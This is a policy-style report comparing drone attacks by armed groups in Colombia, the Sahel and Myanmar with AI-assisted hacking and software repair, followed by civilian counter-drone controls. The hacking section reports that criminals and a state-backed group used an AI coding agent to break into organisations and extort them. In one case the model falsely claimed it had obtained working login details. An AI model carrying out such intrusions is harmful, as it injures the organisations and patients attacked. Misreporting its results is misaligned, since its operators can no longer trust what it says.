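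Defenders did little to stop these strikes. Their counter-drone equipment engaged drones in 10 of the 245 strikes, or 4 per cent. Troops or aircraft fired at drones in 18 other cases, and definitely shot one down in only five of them. Drones also got through at the four sites where the armies had invested most. Jajcay's team in Ukraine lost 31 per cent of its sorties to Russian jamming, whereas Lyammouri and Milnes found only one strike in which the defenders reportedly used jamming, and the jamming failed.

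### Myanmar: the advantage that ended

Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021 and crushed the protests that followed. New armed groups formed across the country and joined ethnic armies that had been fighting the state for decades. Their first reported drone attack came that December, and by July 2025 ACLED had recorded more than 2,100 drone strike events by resistance groups in over 600 places. ACLED ranked Myanmar third for drone events, behind Ukraine and Russia. *How Myanmar’s War Became the World’s Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026) counts Ukraine and Russia as a single war and ranks Myanmar second.

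Myanmar's new resistance groups had hardly any guns or ammunition, so they adapted camera drones and farm drones. The army had jets and saw little need for drones. At first, drones let the resistance attack outposts that it could not have attacked with rifles and roadside bombs. In late 2023 an alliance of three ethnic armies used drones heavily in an offensive that took much of the north-east, and in the first eight months of 2024 resistance forces captured nearly a hundred towns. By the end of that year the BBC estimated that the army had stable control of only 21 per cent of the country.

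The three ethnic armies did not win those towns with drones alone; they also had decades of experience and were among the best-armed insurgents in the country. Arnold found that many newer groups with drones still could not take well-fortified positions because they lacked ammunition, heavy weapons and units large enough to work together. The groups that raided an airbase and an infantry base at Meiktila with 24 drones in November 2024 spent nearly a year planning the attack. They lost a dozen drones in the trials and the raid, and damaged two aircraft and two weapons factories.

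The army responded by putting jammers at almost all of its major bases. It also set up a drone unit in early 2024, with training from China and Russia, and copied some of the resistance's designs. By mid-2025, ACLED had recorded more than 570 drone strike events by the army, which killed at least 191 people, at least 158 of them civilians. This is one death for every three events, about twice the Colombian rate, though each event can cover several strikes.

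The army also tried to cut off the supply of drone parts to the resistance. It asked China in September 2024 to stop such exports, and reportedly had people arrested for selling parts inside Myanmar. A farm drone that cost the equivalent of $3,000 in 2023 cost about $6,250 by 2025, although closed borders and a falling currency account for part of the rise.

Higher prices and jamming compound each other. A farm drone can fly again, so the earlier formula needs changing. If a group loses a drone in a share *l* of its sorties and hits its target in a share *h*, each hit costs

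*C* = *a* × *l* / *h*

leaving out the munition. When every drone is destroyed, *l* is 1 and this is the old formula. Suppose, with invented rates, that a group loses a $3,000 drone once in ten sorties and succeeds in half of them. Each hit costs $600. If jamming raises the losses to one sortie in two and cuts successes to one in four, and the price rises to $6,250, each hit costs $12,500, or about 21 times as much. The doubled price accounts for only a factor of two. Jamming does the rest, because it removes the saving from reuse.

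Small groups felt this most. One in the Sagaing region told ACLED that it had gone back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones to jammers. Better-funded ethnic armies could still get round the problem. In DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025), Su Mon Thant, who wrote the ACLED study, said that resistance drone units could not match the army's. The Centre on Armed Groups' *Drone warfare and technological change in Myanmar* also found that the resistance was falling behind after its head start. It says that the resistance's scattered, self-reliant units were good at inventing things but hard to combine in large operations.

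By the middle of 2025 the army had stopped the resistance's advance and retaken some towns and roads, but not most of the territory it had lost. *The Growing Drone Wars In Myanmar* (Kannan, 2026) describes the war as being in a second, more dangerous phase. The resistance's advantage in drones had lasted about three years, from December 2021 to late 2024, while in Ukraine each side's lead lasted only months. The army's slowness probably explains much of the difference. Arnold blames this slowness on fixed habits and centralised buying. The army caught up only with help from two large states.

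### How the knowledge travelled

Commercial sales were the most important source of drones in all three places. Groups bought camera and farm drones, mostly Chinese-made, and many of the first pilots in Myanmar had used farm drones before the war. Limits on these sales have begun to have an effect, but they came after the groups had learned to fly the drones.

Online instruction helped armed groups in Myanmar a great deal, but there is less evidence that it did so elsewhere. Many of the new fighters were young people from the cities who could find videos and manuals online. They also posted film of their attacks on Facebook and TikTok, which attracted money and imitators. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, lists commercial parts, open-source knowledge, informal networks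 and improvised production as the main reasons drones spread so quickly in Myanmar.

Armed groups have also learned from each other. Some of Myanmar's resistance organisations specialise in training others and supplying them with materials. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, suggested in 2025 that JNIM in the Sahel may have learned from joint operations with the FLA and from former FLA members who joined JNIM. The gap between one Sahelian group first using a method and another doing so has shrunk to as little as two months.

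State sponsors were decisive for the Houthis' long-range drones. In Myanmar, the states that provided help gave it to the army. According to Lyammouri and Milnes, the FLA and JNIM have no sponsor.

The evidence that veterans will spread drone skills consists mostly of forecasts. The war in Ukraine continues, so mass demobilisation has not begun. War on the Rocks, an American defence website, published a warning that soldiers leaving the Russian and Ukrainian armies will spread drone skills to violent groups worldwide. GI-TOC (2025), a research network that studies organised crime, consulted Ukrainian pilots to map how their skills could pass to criminals, and noted that Mexican criminals already have fibre-optic drones. Those drones show that the technology has spread, but criminals can buy them without a Ukrainian veteran's help.

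### What spread and what did not

The ability to fly a small armed drone a short distance, with a pilot watching the video feed, has spread to every region where armed groups wanted it. They needed ordinary shops, some practice and a supply of munitions. This spread supports the precise mass argument.

The table sets the three records side by side. The monthly rates come from different counters and are only a rough guide.

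| | Colombia | Sahel and neighbours | Myanmar's resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded attacks | 323 in nine months | 245 in 34 months | over 2,100 in 43 months |
| Attacks per month | 36 | 7 | 49 |
| What limited the groups | unclear | drones, pilots or both | ammunition, coordination, later jamming and prices |
| The state's reply | a plan without a contract | equipment engaged drones in 10 cases | jammers, its own fleet, pressure on suppliers |
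| How long the advantage lasted | continuing | continuing | about three years |

Armed groups elsewhere have not matched the volume of drone strikes in Ukraine. Ukraine counted 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025, or about 94 an hour. At that rate, its forces would match the Myanmar resistance's entire recorded total in less than a day and Colombia's total for the first nine months of 2026 in about three and a half hours. Even if each ACLED event in Myanmar covered ten strikes, Ukraine would match the total in nine days. Workshops like the one in Pasto might narrow the gap a little.

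Long-range drones have not spread either, except through sponsors. None of the studies of these three wars describes a non-state group with drones that have anything like the Shahed's range. Myanmar's army built a drone with a similar shape, but it carries 2 kilograms, compared with about 50 for the Shahed.

There is also no confirmed case of autonomy. Lyammouri and Milnes write that FLA pilots adjust a "lock" on their targets, which could mean that they use tracking software or simply that they keep the target in view. Either way, a person was still choosing what to hit.

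### Fishman's argument about crude weapons

Fishman argues that armed groups will cross that last barrier sooner than people expect. He used to run Facebook's work against terrorist groups and now helps run Cinder, a company that sells safety tools to AI firms. He acknowledges this commercial interest.

Fishman argues that unreliable software deters armies more than it deters groups that attack soft targets. An open-weight model weaker than the leading ones would be enough for such a group, because it runs on simple hardware and no company supervises its use. He doubts that these tools would change much on the Ukrainian front, where both armies hide and jam signals, but thinks they could be disastrous if used against civilians. He expects such attacks within the next few years.

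The records up to late 2026 contain no confirmed example of software flying the last seconds of an attack. This is only limited evidence that it hasn't happened, because a researcher working from video and news reports would struggle to tell whether software or a pilot was in control. The Gao raid is better evidence that groups still relied on pilots. It was the largest in the region, carried out by the region's most skilled group, and the FLA trained 18 people to fly it. A group with working software that it trusted would have had good reason to use fewer pilots.

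The records also raise doubts about who would want these weapons. Fishman's reasoning applies to groups that don't mind whom they hit. Most Colombian drone attacks have targeted police, soldiers and rivals, and 69 per cent of the Sahelian strikes hit fixed positions such as bases and militia camps. A drone that often picks the wrong target is a poor choice for such attacks, as it would be for an army. Fishman's reasoning applies better to the Islamic State's branches and lone attackers, but they account for a small part of the attacks that ACLED and the others have counted.

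A more serious objection to the argument is that the groups have managed without AI. The share of Sahelian strikes flown by advanced pilots rose fivefold in a year through practice alone. If Lyammouri and Milnes are right that the groups are shorter of drones than of skill, software that replaces pilots does not address their main shortage.

Software could still help by making each drone more likely to hit. If a guidance module raised an ordinary pilot's success rate from 15 to 75 per cent, as the most favourable CSIS figures for Ukraine suggest, a group with 50 drones could expect about 37 hits instead of 7 or 8. For a group that cannot buy more drones, that would have the same effect as having five times as many. Groups would benefit whether or not they aim carefully, and they would need only terminal guidance.

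CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* makes a more cautious forecast than Fishman's. It expects AI to strengthen existing trends, such as attacks by individuals and online propaganda, more than to create new kinds of terrorism. It also expects AI to strengthen the authorities who pursue terrorists. Fishman also expects familiar attacks by smaller groups, so the two forecasts differ mainly on timing and on who gains more. The record is too short to settle either question. Fishman's precedent is al-Qaeda, which ignored social media in 2007 but was using it seriously three years later.

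## AI-assisted hacking and the cost of repairing software

Armed groups have done most of their damage with drones that people fly by hand. In hacking, AI can do much of the attacker's work, so hacking is the closest test of the prediction that people with little money or skill will soon be able to attack effectively. Defenders can use the same AI, but it leaves them with more work than it leaves attackers.

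### What each side pays

A hacker has to find a weakness in software, use it to break in, and profit from the intrusion, usually by demanding a ransom or selling stolen data. Researchers and developers also look for flaws, and the people who maintain the program write a repair, called a patch. Every organisation that runs the program then has to install the patch, and many test it first in case it breaks something else.

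Let *f* be the cost of finding a flaw and building a working attack, *n* the number of organisations the attacker tries, *t* the cost of each try, and *u* the share of those organisations that have not installed the repair. The cost per victim is

*C* = (*f* + *n* × *t*) / (*n* × *u*)

In an invented example, a flaw costs $50,000 to find and prepare for use, and the attacker tries it on 1,000 organisations at $10 each. If 40 per cent of them have not installed the repair, the attacker gets 400 victims at $150 each. If AI cuts the $50,000 to $5,000, the cost per victim falls to $37.50. But if 99 per cent of the organisations had installed the repair, the attacker with AI would get only ten victims, at $1,500 each. In this example, the share of organisations that install the repair affects the cost per victim more than a tenfold fall in the cost of finding flaws.

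The same formula fits a Shahed, with the licence and the factory as *f*. Each try uses up a drone that costs about $35,000, so the cost per hit can never fall below that, however many Russia launches. A hacker's tries cost so little that the cost per victim keeps falling as the hacker tries more organisations.

If the repair costs $20,000 to write and each of the 1,000 organisations spends $2,000 on testing and installing it, the defenders spend $2.02 million in total. An AI that wrote the repair for free would reduce that by about 1 per cent.

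Software repair has no useful cost-exchange ratio, because one repair stops every later attack through that flaw on any system where the repair is installed, whereas an interceptor stops one drone. Calculating what defenders spent per attack prevented would require knowing how many attacks would otherwise have happened.

The formula also leaves out the last stage of the crime, which is making money from the stolen data. Somebody has to buy the data or pay to keep it private, and a criminal who breaks into 400 organisations has to deal with 400 victims.

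### Intrusions on record

Much of the public evidence comes from AI companies, which can see what customers do with their models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month, including health-care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless they paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Anthropic thought an operation like this would previously have needed a team.

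If that person's month of work was worth $10,000 and the AI subscription cost $200, the attacks cost $600 per victim, nearly all of it labour. But Anthropic described the criminal, who had given the model written instructions on how to work, as sophisticated. So in this case AI multiplied the output of someone who already knew how to hack.

A better example of low skill in the same report was a seller in Britain who offered ransomware for $400 to $1,200. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. According to Anthropic, the seller could not have built the main parts without Claude. The report did not establish how much harm the buyers did.

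In February 2026 Amazon described a larger case, in which a Russian-speaking criminal or small group with limited skills used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in a little over five weeks. The owners had not set up basic protections, and the attackers mostly gave up on well-defended networks. In the formula's terms, AI had made *t* very small, and the attackers looked for places where *u* was still high.

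In the best-known state case, Anthropic detected a group in September 2025 that it judged, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 companies and government agencies and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. People still chose the targets and built the system that directed the model. They also had to check its results, because it sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for anyone to verify the account.

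The lone criminal had more victims than the state-backed group but was not necessarily more capable, since criminals can target whoever is easiest to break into, while spies usually want something from a particular organisation. OpenAI's October 2025 report was more reassuring than Anthropic's. It found that hostile groups were using AI to speed up their existing methods and were not gaining new abilities from the company's models.

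These reports cover only what a company noticed on its own service. Nobody can monitor attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines in the same way, so the true number of AI-assisted intrusions is probably higher. The companies also have reasons to publish striking cases, which show that they are vigilant and that their models are powerful.

Much of what AI produces for would-be hackers is worthless. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that researchers at VulnCheck, a security firm, had reviewed more than 17,800 public samples of attack code and analyses of flaws by mid-August. Fake code written by AI had become common for well-publicised flaws. The researchers most often rejected an entry because it contained no attack code at all.

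### A hundred thousand recorded flaws

Defenders publish most known software flaws in a public register, where each one gets an identifier called a CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article from KIberblick, a German site about AI, reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. By the next morning another tracker had counted 97,664, more than double its total of 48,150 for all of 2025.

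The number of new flaws found each month also rose during the year, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google's researchers (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Zero Day Clock, a site that compiles public records of flaws and attacks, counted 57,883 in the first eight months. If the trackers' counts are comparable, the monthly total has been about 16,000 since August.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searches of code. Anthropic's much-discussed models account for little of it. By 9 November VulnCheck had traced 442 entries to the company, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total. Most of the others came from the many researchers and companies that now use AI tools to search code.

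More organisations can now issue identifiers, so people record flaws that would once have gone unlisted. This explains part of the growth in recorded flaws, independently of AI or software quality. Zero Day Clock therefore does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number recorded.

### What a steady share of exploited flaws means

VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, much the same share as before. If that share holds while the number of recorded flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. At 1.4 per cent, attackers would have used about 670 of the flaws recorded in 2025 and about 1,400 of those recorded so far in 2026.

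Counts of exploited flaws show a smaller rise, or none. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, against 194 in the same period of 2025. Because many more flaws were recorded, the share exploited within a month fell from about 0.8 to about 0.5 per cent, by a rough calculation from the trackers' totals. Google, which counts differently, found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that rate the full-year figure would be about 210, an increase of two-thirds.

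| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws recorded | 48,150 | about 100,000 by mid-November |
| Exploited within 31 days of publication, first half (VulnCheck) | 194 | about 200 |
| Disclosed and exploited in the same period (Greig, from Google) | 127 in the year | 141 in eight months |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days | 80 days, first half |

The last row comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. A share calculated so soon is hard to trust, because about two-fifths of the flaws recorded in 2026 were less than 80 days old in mid-November, and many that attackers will eventually use are not yet in the count. The 2025 figures probably had the same problem. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* gave 422 exploited flaws for that year, well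 below the 670 that a share of 1.4 per cent implies.

The share also does not measure harm. A flaw that attackers use against one company counts the same as one they use against ten thousand, and a flaw they use without anyone noticing does not count. The share may be low because attackers have no use for the flaws or because defenders repaired them in time.

Of 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck attributed to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 per cent. That is about the same share as for all flaws, which suggests that AI is finding neither only trivial flaws nor mainly ones that attackers can use. With only 14 cases, though, chance could easily have moved the share to 1 or 2 per cent.

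Attackers are exploiting software flaws sooner. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) quotes a researcher whose team watched an attacker build a working attack on a critical flaw within nine hours of its disclosure. *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, published by Qualys, which sells repair tools, cites Google's estimate that the average time to exploitation fell to minus one day in 2024 and minus seven days in 2025, meaning that, on average, attackers were using flaws before a repair came out. VulnCheck's median is 80 days, but it measures the time from a flaw's publication to its addition to a list of known exploited flaws. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can also pull an average below zero.

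### Repair is the slow part

Microsoft issued repairs for more than 1,400 flaws on 13 October 2026, according to Krebs (2026) in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. In all of 2020, its previous record year, it repaired 1,261. Microsoft had already issued nearly 1,000 repairs in September 2026, about ten times the normal monthly number. The company credits language models with finding so many flaws. Anthropic describes a similar increase at the security company Palo Alto Networks, where one release contained over five times as many patches as usual.

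Each large batch means more testing for Microsoft's customers. By then, only 26 Microsoft flaws had appeared in 2026 on the US government's list of known exploited flaws, out of more than 4,000 that the company had repaired. Tyler Reguly of the security firm Fortra advised customers to install those 26 repairs first. That is sensible, although under this approach a flaw gets priority only after attackers have used it against someone else.

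Large companies can pay people to write repairs, but much of the software that everyone depends on is open-source, and small teams or unpaid volunteers maintain it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, has searched more than 1,000 such projects for flaws. It also gives selected companies access to Mythos, a model that is especially good at finding them.

By 2 November, according to Anthropic's dashboard (2026), the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports, 3,225 of them without an outside check, to the maintainers of 680 projects. The maintainers had released repairs for 629 of the reported flaws, or 12 per cent.

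*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a much lower count by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck. He found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, against 4,866 others that the company had reported to maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, even if they never answered the report, while Garrity used the ledger's narrower "fixed" label. The 629 is the better measure of how much software has a repair. Neither figure measures how many users have installed one, as Anthropic acknowledges.

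In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity also points out that Anthropic's total of possible flaws grew by nearly 12,000 between early September and early November, while the ledger gained 4,613 entries and only 15 fixes. Many of the reports were only weeks old, so some of the delay is the normal time repairs take. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the 1,654 duplicates are not evidence, as Garrity suggests, that other people find and repair flaws while reports wait.

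There is good evidence for his broader complaint that the work has moved to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool used by a vast number of programs, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck tracked, curl's maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Since late October they have handled low- and medium-severity reports in public because they could not keep up with the number arriving from all sources. In one analysis, Claude rated 91.5 per cent of its findings as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3 per cent.

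Checking a flaw before reporting it seems to help a great deal in getting it repaired. KIberblick, which runs its own small AI search, tests each finding and sends maintainers evidence they can reproduce. It says they have repaired 80 per cent of the 120 flaws it reported in 15 projects. The comparison with Glasswing's 12 per cent is unfair in some ways, because KIberblick's operation is tiny and it is describing its own success. But the comparison supports Anthropic's account that human review limits the speed of the whole programme. Anthropic has confirmed flaws that it has not yet reported because it does not have enough people.

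AI can also write repairs. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to repair six serious and complicated flaws. A repair counted as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and left the program's normal behaviour unchanged. Both models had low success rates. They often closed some routes and missed others, or wrote repairs that passed the tests without removing the cause. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and six hard flaws are a severe test, so the result probably understates what AI can do now. It still gives maintainers good reason to read an AI's repair before releasing it.

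Installing fixes is slower still. SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows* describes a study by the credit-rating agency Moody's, which found that 60 per cent of the organisations it examined in 2025 had at least one flaw visible from outside that the US government had publicly listed as in use by attackers. In any given month, nearly 40 per cent had one that was more than 45 days old. Moody's (2026) notes that the government added only about 20 flaws a month to the list in 2025, so the length of the list does not explain the delay.

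NotPetya, a destructive program that Russia released in Ukraine in 2017, shows how expensive it can be to delay installing software repairs. It spread around the world and did more than $10 billion of damage, about three months after Microsoft had released a repair for the main flaw it used.

A published repair can also help attackers by showing where the flaw was. Google's researchers think hackers may now use AI mainly to exploit flaws that already have repairs, and less to discover new ones. If so, organisations would have to install each repair before attackers could use it to find and exploit the flaw. Microsoft released 1,400 repairs on one day in October.

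### Who gains, according to CNAS

*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes the fullest argument that AI could favour hackers. It starts from the view that attackers already had an advantage, since defenders must protect everything and an attacker needs to succeed only once. Until now, AI has on balance helped defenders, for instance by spotting malicious programs faster than people could. Withers gives three reasons why that might change, but stresses that none of them makes the change inevitable.

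The cost of running the most powerful models could favour attackers. Older security software needed little computing, so a company could run it everywhere. If the best AI is expensive to run, a defender may not be able to afford to use it on all its systems, while an attacker can spend the same money on one promising part. If a thorough search costs $1,000 per system, a company with 5,000 systems has to spend $5 million to search them all, but an attacker can start with $1,000.

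Withers's argument is weaker for widely shared software, because one search of an open-source program serves everyone who uses it, and AI of a given ability keeps getting cheaper to run. In Glasswing, Anthropic's models had produced about six times as many possible flaws as people had checked, so skilled labour ran out well before computing did. The argument also fits poorly with the prediction about low-resource actors. If the best attacks need expensive computing, states and rich criminal gangs will benefit most.

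Withers also worries that AI could automate whole attacks. A sophisticated operation takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which helps to explain why hacking played a modest part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. An AI that could run every stage alone would remove that limit, and a state could launch many attacks at the moment its army moved. In September 2025 Withers judged that models were only beginning to develop this ability. Two months later Anthropic described the Chinese campaign in which the model did most of the work. The forecast was already coming true, although the campaign still needed people and failed to break into most of its targets.

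The third concern is reliability. An attacker whose AI makes a mistake loses one target and moves to the next, but a hospital whose AI installs a faulty repair may lose its own records system. Defenders therefore have to keep a person in charge at points where attackers do not, as the faulty repairs found by Mierczuk and colleagues show. Fishman makes much the same argument about crude autonomous weapons, but it is more convincing for hacking, because an armed group that sends a drone to the wrong place has lost a scarce drone, while a hacker who fails has lost almost nothing.

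Corsi and colleagues add that the attacker's advantage should grow with the number of systems that need protecting. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, by contrast, the defence wins once both sides search hard enough. But the model assumes that a flaw stops mattering as soon as the defender finds it. The 2026 figures make it possible to ask what happens without that assumption.

Take their program with ten flaws again, and let *e* be the effort of each side, measured as the number of flaws it finds on average. Suppose that defenders repair only a share *k* of the flaws they find before an attacker can use them. The attacker is then left with

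*G* = *e* × (1 − *k* × *e* / 10)

usable flaws on average. Setting *k* to 1 gives Garfinkel and Dafoe's original result.

| Share repaired in time | Effort 2 | Effort 5 | Effort 8 | Effort 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 12% (Glasswing's share so far) | 2.0 | 4.7 | 7.2 | 8.8 |

The attacker's gain peaks at an effort of 5/*k*, where *k* is the share of the flaws defenders find that they repair in time. If *k* is half or less, the peak is at an effort of ten or more. Both sides have found every flaw by an effort of ten, so better AI helps the attacker all the way up to that point. Better search can begin to favour defenders only if they repair, in time, more than half of the flaws they find.

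The last row is too pessimistic as a forecast. Many of Anthropic's reports were new, and maintainers will repair more of them. Real attackers also have less access to the strongest models than Anthropic has, so the two sides' efforts are unequal. But even a high repair rate overstates *k* if users do not install the repairs, because attackers need only target the organisations that have not installed them.

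### Hacking and drones compared

| | Drone attack | AI-assisted hacking |
|---|---|---|
| One more attempt costs | a drone, from $500 to well over $100,000 | some computing and the operator's time |
| The attacker also needs | parts, explosives, a launch site within range, often a trained pilot | an internet connection, a target with an open flaw, a way to get paid |
| The defence makes | an interceptor that stops one drone | a repair that closes a flaw for good |
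| One more copy of the defence costs | as much as the first | almost nothing |
| The defence works | wherever crews and sensors are in place | only where someone has installed it |

A software company needs to write a repair only once, whereas Ukraine could send more than 1,500 interceptor drones a day to its front-line units because factories kept building them. This often gives defenders a large advantage when a company like Microsoft sends updates straight to its users' machines. Otherwise, each company has to install the repair itself, and doing so mainly protects that company, while an air defence crew outside Kyiv protects everyone in the city.

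The attacker's savings are more certain. Hacking a hospital requires no smuggled parts and no workshop like the one in Pasto for police to find. The attacker can be on another continent, beyond the reach of the victim's police, and can try thousands of targets in the time an FPV crew needs for one sortie. A low-resource actor could copy very little of Russia's Shahed campaign, but the criminals Amazon described reached over 55 countries with few skills and commercial AI services.

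Attackers still need skill, though perhaps more for choosing targets and getting paid than for breaking in. The documented cases support a modest version of the prediction. AI has made competent hackers much more productive and has let some unskilled ones get into poorly protected networks. No unskilled attacker in the cases from 2025 and early 2026 used AI to defeat a well-protected organisation, but models have improved a good deal since then.

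It is hard to say how long the attackers' advantage lasts, because it restarts with each flaw and ends at a different time for each organisation. Ukraine needed about three months to go from a few hundred suitable interceptors to stopping 80 per cent of Russia's jet-powered drones. Nearly 40 per cent of the organisations in the Moody's study left a known exploited flaw open for half that time, even though a repair was usually available to download.

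Opinion is divided on whether AI will favour attackers or defenders in the near term. Garrity said in mid-2026 that leading AI models were, for now, more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. The experts whom Axios consulted in July expected defenders to benefit in the long run, as AI repairs old programs and writes new ones with fewer flaws. But they expected attackers to automate first, leaving a gap of two to three years.

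## Civilian measures against drones: sales controls, parts sanctions and site protection

DJI, a Chinese company that is the world's largest maker of civilian drones, was able to write flight limits into every drone it sold. Governments have also tried to control the sale of drones and their parts, and to protect the places that drones might reach. Each of these measures is difficult because attackers want the same drones and parts as farmers and film crews.

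### Flight limits and remote identification

DJI began blocking flights around airports in 2013 and added more zones in 2015 and 2016, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). The method, called geofencing, compares the drone's position with a map and stops it from entering a restricted area.

On 13 January 2025 DJI stopped automatically blocking its drones from flying into no-fly zones in the United States. The zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones", based on the aviation regulator's data, where pilots get an alert but can fly on (DroneDJ's *No more automatic No-Fly Zones* (2025)). They include airports, power plants and the White House, and DJI was dropping the blocks in EU countries too, according to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*. DJI argued that the law makes the operator responsible. It told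 Hunterbrook that it had given the authorities the tools to enforce existing rules (*China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*).

The old limits did not stop everyone. Days before they were removed, a small DJI drone damaged the wing of a plane fighting the Los Angeles wildfires and put it out of service for a time. The crash is therefore not evidence that removing the limits did harm. The blocks probably worked best on careless pilots, who are now stopped only if they read the warning and obey it.

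Remote identification makes a drone broadcast its identity, its position and the pilot's location so that police can find the pilot. It doesn't stop a drone from flying, and it deters only people who fear being found. Pilots can switch it off on DJI models weighing less than 250 grams. The drone that hit the plane was one of these and may not have been transmitting, so the FBI said it would have to find the pilot by "investigative means".

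DJI sold a receiver that showed where the operators of its drones were, and in the war in Ukraine, Russia could use it to find Ukrainian pilots. DJI said that nobody could disable the function, but both Ukrainians and Russians got round it by changing the drones' software, according to *Drones*, a RUSI paper on supply chains (Tollast, 2025). Both armies also overrode factory settings such as the altitude limit. By one account, people modified DJI's software 40 times in two years of war. A software limit can prevent a hobbyist's mistake, but an armed group needs only one person who can remove it, or a copy of a version that someone else has altered. Makers of open-weight AI models have the same problem, because users can remove the safeguards.

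### China's controls on parts

China makes about three-quarters of the world's drones and most of the cheap parts, so its export rules could matter more than any other country's. DJI stopped selling directly to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022. The Chinese government restricted exports of long-range drones in June 2023 and required licences that September for engines, thermal cameras and radio equipment. Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal*, a Ukrainian study of the drone industry, says further controls in September 2024 covered flight controllers, frames, motors, radio modules and cameras.

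China's official description of that last round sounds milder. Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry adjusts UAV export controls* (2024) mentions thermal cameras, targeting lasers and precise navigation instruments, and says the ministry would lift temporary controls on some consumer drones. The difference may come from how officials applied the rules. Ukrainian companies found that the new restrictions made it harder to send motors, cameras and radio parts by parcel post, which small workshops relied on.

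The controls delayed deliveries and raised prices. Of 30 Ukrainian manufacturers that the Snake Island Institute surveyed, 12 reported late deliveries from China and seven reported trouble with customs or logistics. The price of a DJI Mavic 3, a popular camera drone, rose from about $2,600 to $2,900 in 2022. By early 2024 some components had tripled in price.

China's export restrictions did not stop Ukrainian drone production. Ukraine's spending on imported drone components rose from $17.6 million in 2023 to $135.5 million in 2024, and the price of a basic FPV drone hardly changed. China's share of those imports fell from nearly 90 per cent at the start of 2024 to about 38 per cent in the first half of 2025, with most of the rest coming from the European Union. Ukraine remained more dependent on China than this fall suggests, because 29 of the 30 manufacturers still imported from there.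 CSIS's *Why China's UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine's Negotiating Power* says that Ukrainian companies use European intermediaries to get round the restrictions, so some of the "European" parts are probably Chinese. Oleksiy Babenko of the drone maker Vyriy said that buying through third countries added only 1 to 2 per cent to the price, though the lost time mattered more.

Russia has had better access to Chinese parts. Chinese firms reportedly sent sanctioned Russian drone producers at least $67 million worth of parts and materials in 2023 and 2024, including $14.5 million to companies involved in making Shaheds at Alabuga. Russians have also bought whole factories. The founder of the Ukrainian company TAF Drones was negotiating for the entire output of a Chinese plant, about 100,000 motors a month, when Russians bought the plant.

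Sales controls work as a political tool when a state applies them unevenly, and this can make them more effective against a weak buyer. Myanmar's resistance had no European intermediaries and no money to buy factories, so it could not easily get round the limits that helped double the price of its farm drones.

### American limits on foreign drones

The United States has restricted foreign drones mainly because it fears spying and dependence on China. On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve radio equipment before companies can sell it in the country, added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List, so new models cannot get that approval. According to the law firm Steptoe, drones are the only equipment category on the list that explicitly includes components.

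The FCC (2025) also named criminals and terrorists among its reasons, and mentioned the football World Cup that the United States was about to host. But its fact sheet said the decision applied only from then on and would not disrupt the use of drones the FCC had already authorised. Someone planning an attack could still fly a DJI drone bought the year before. In January 2026 the FCC exempted drones on the Pentagon's approved "Blue UAS" list, and their components, until 1 January 2027 (Inside Global Tech (2026)).

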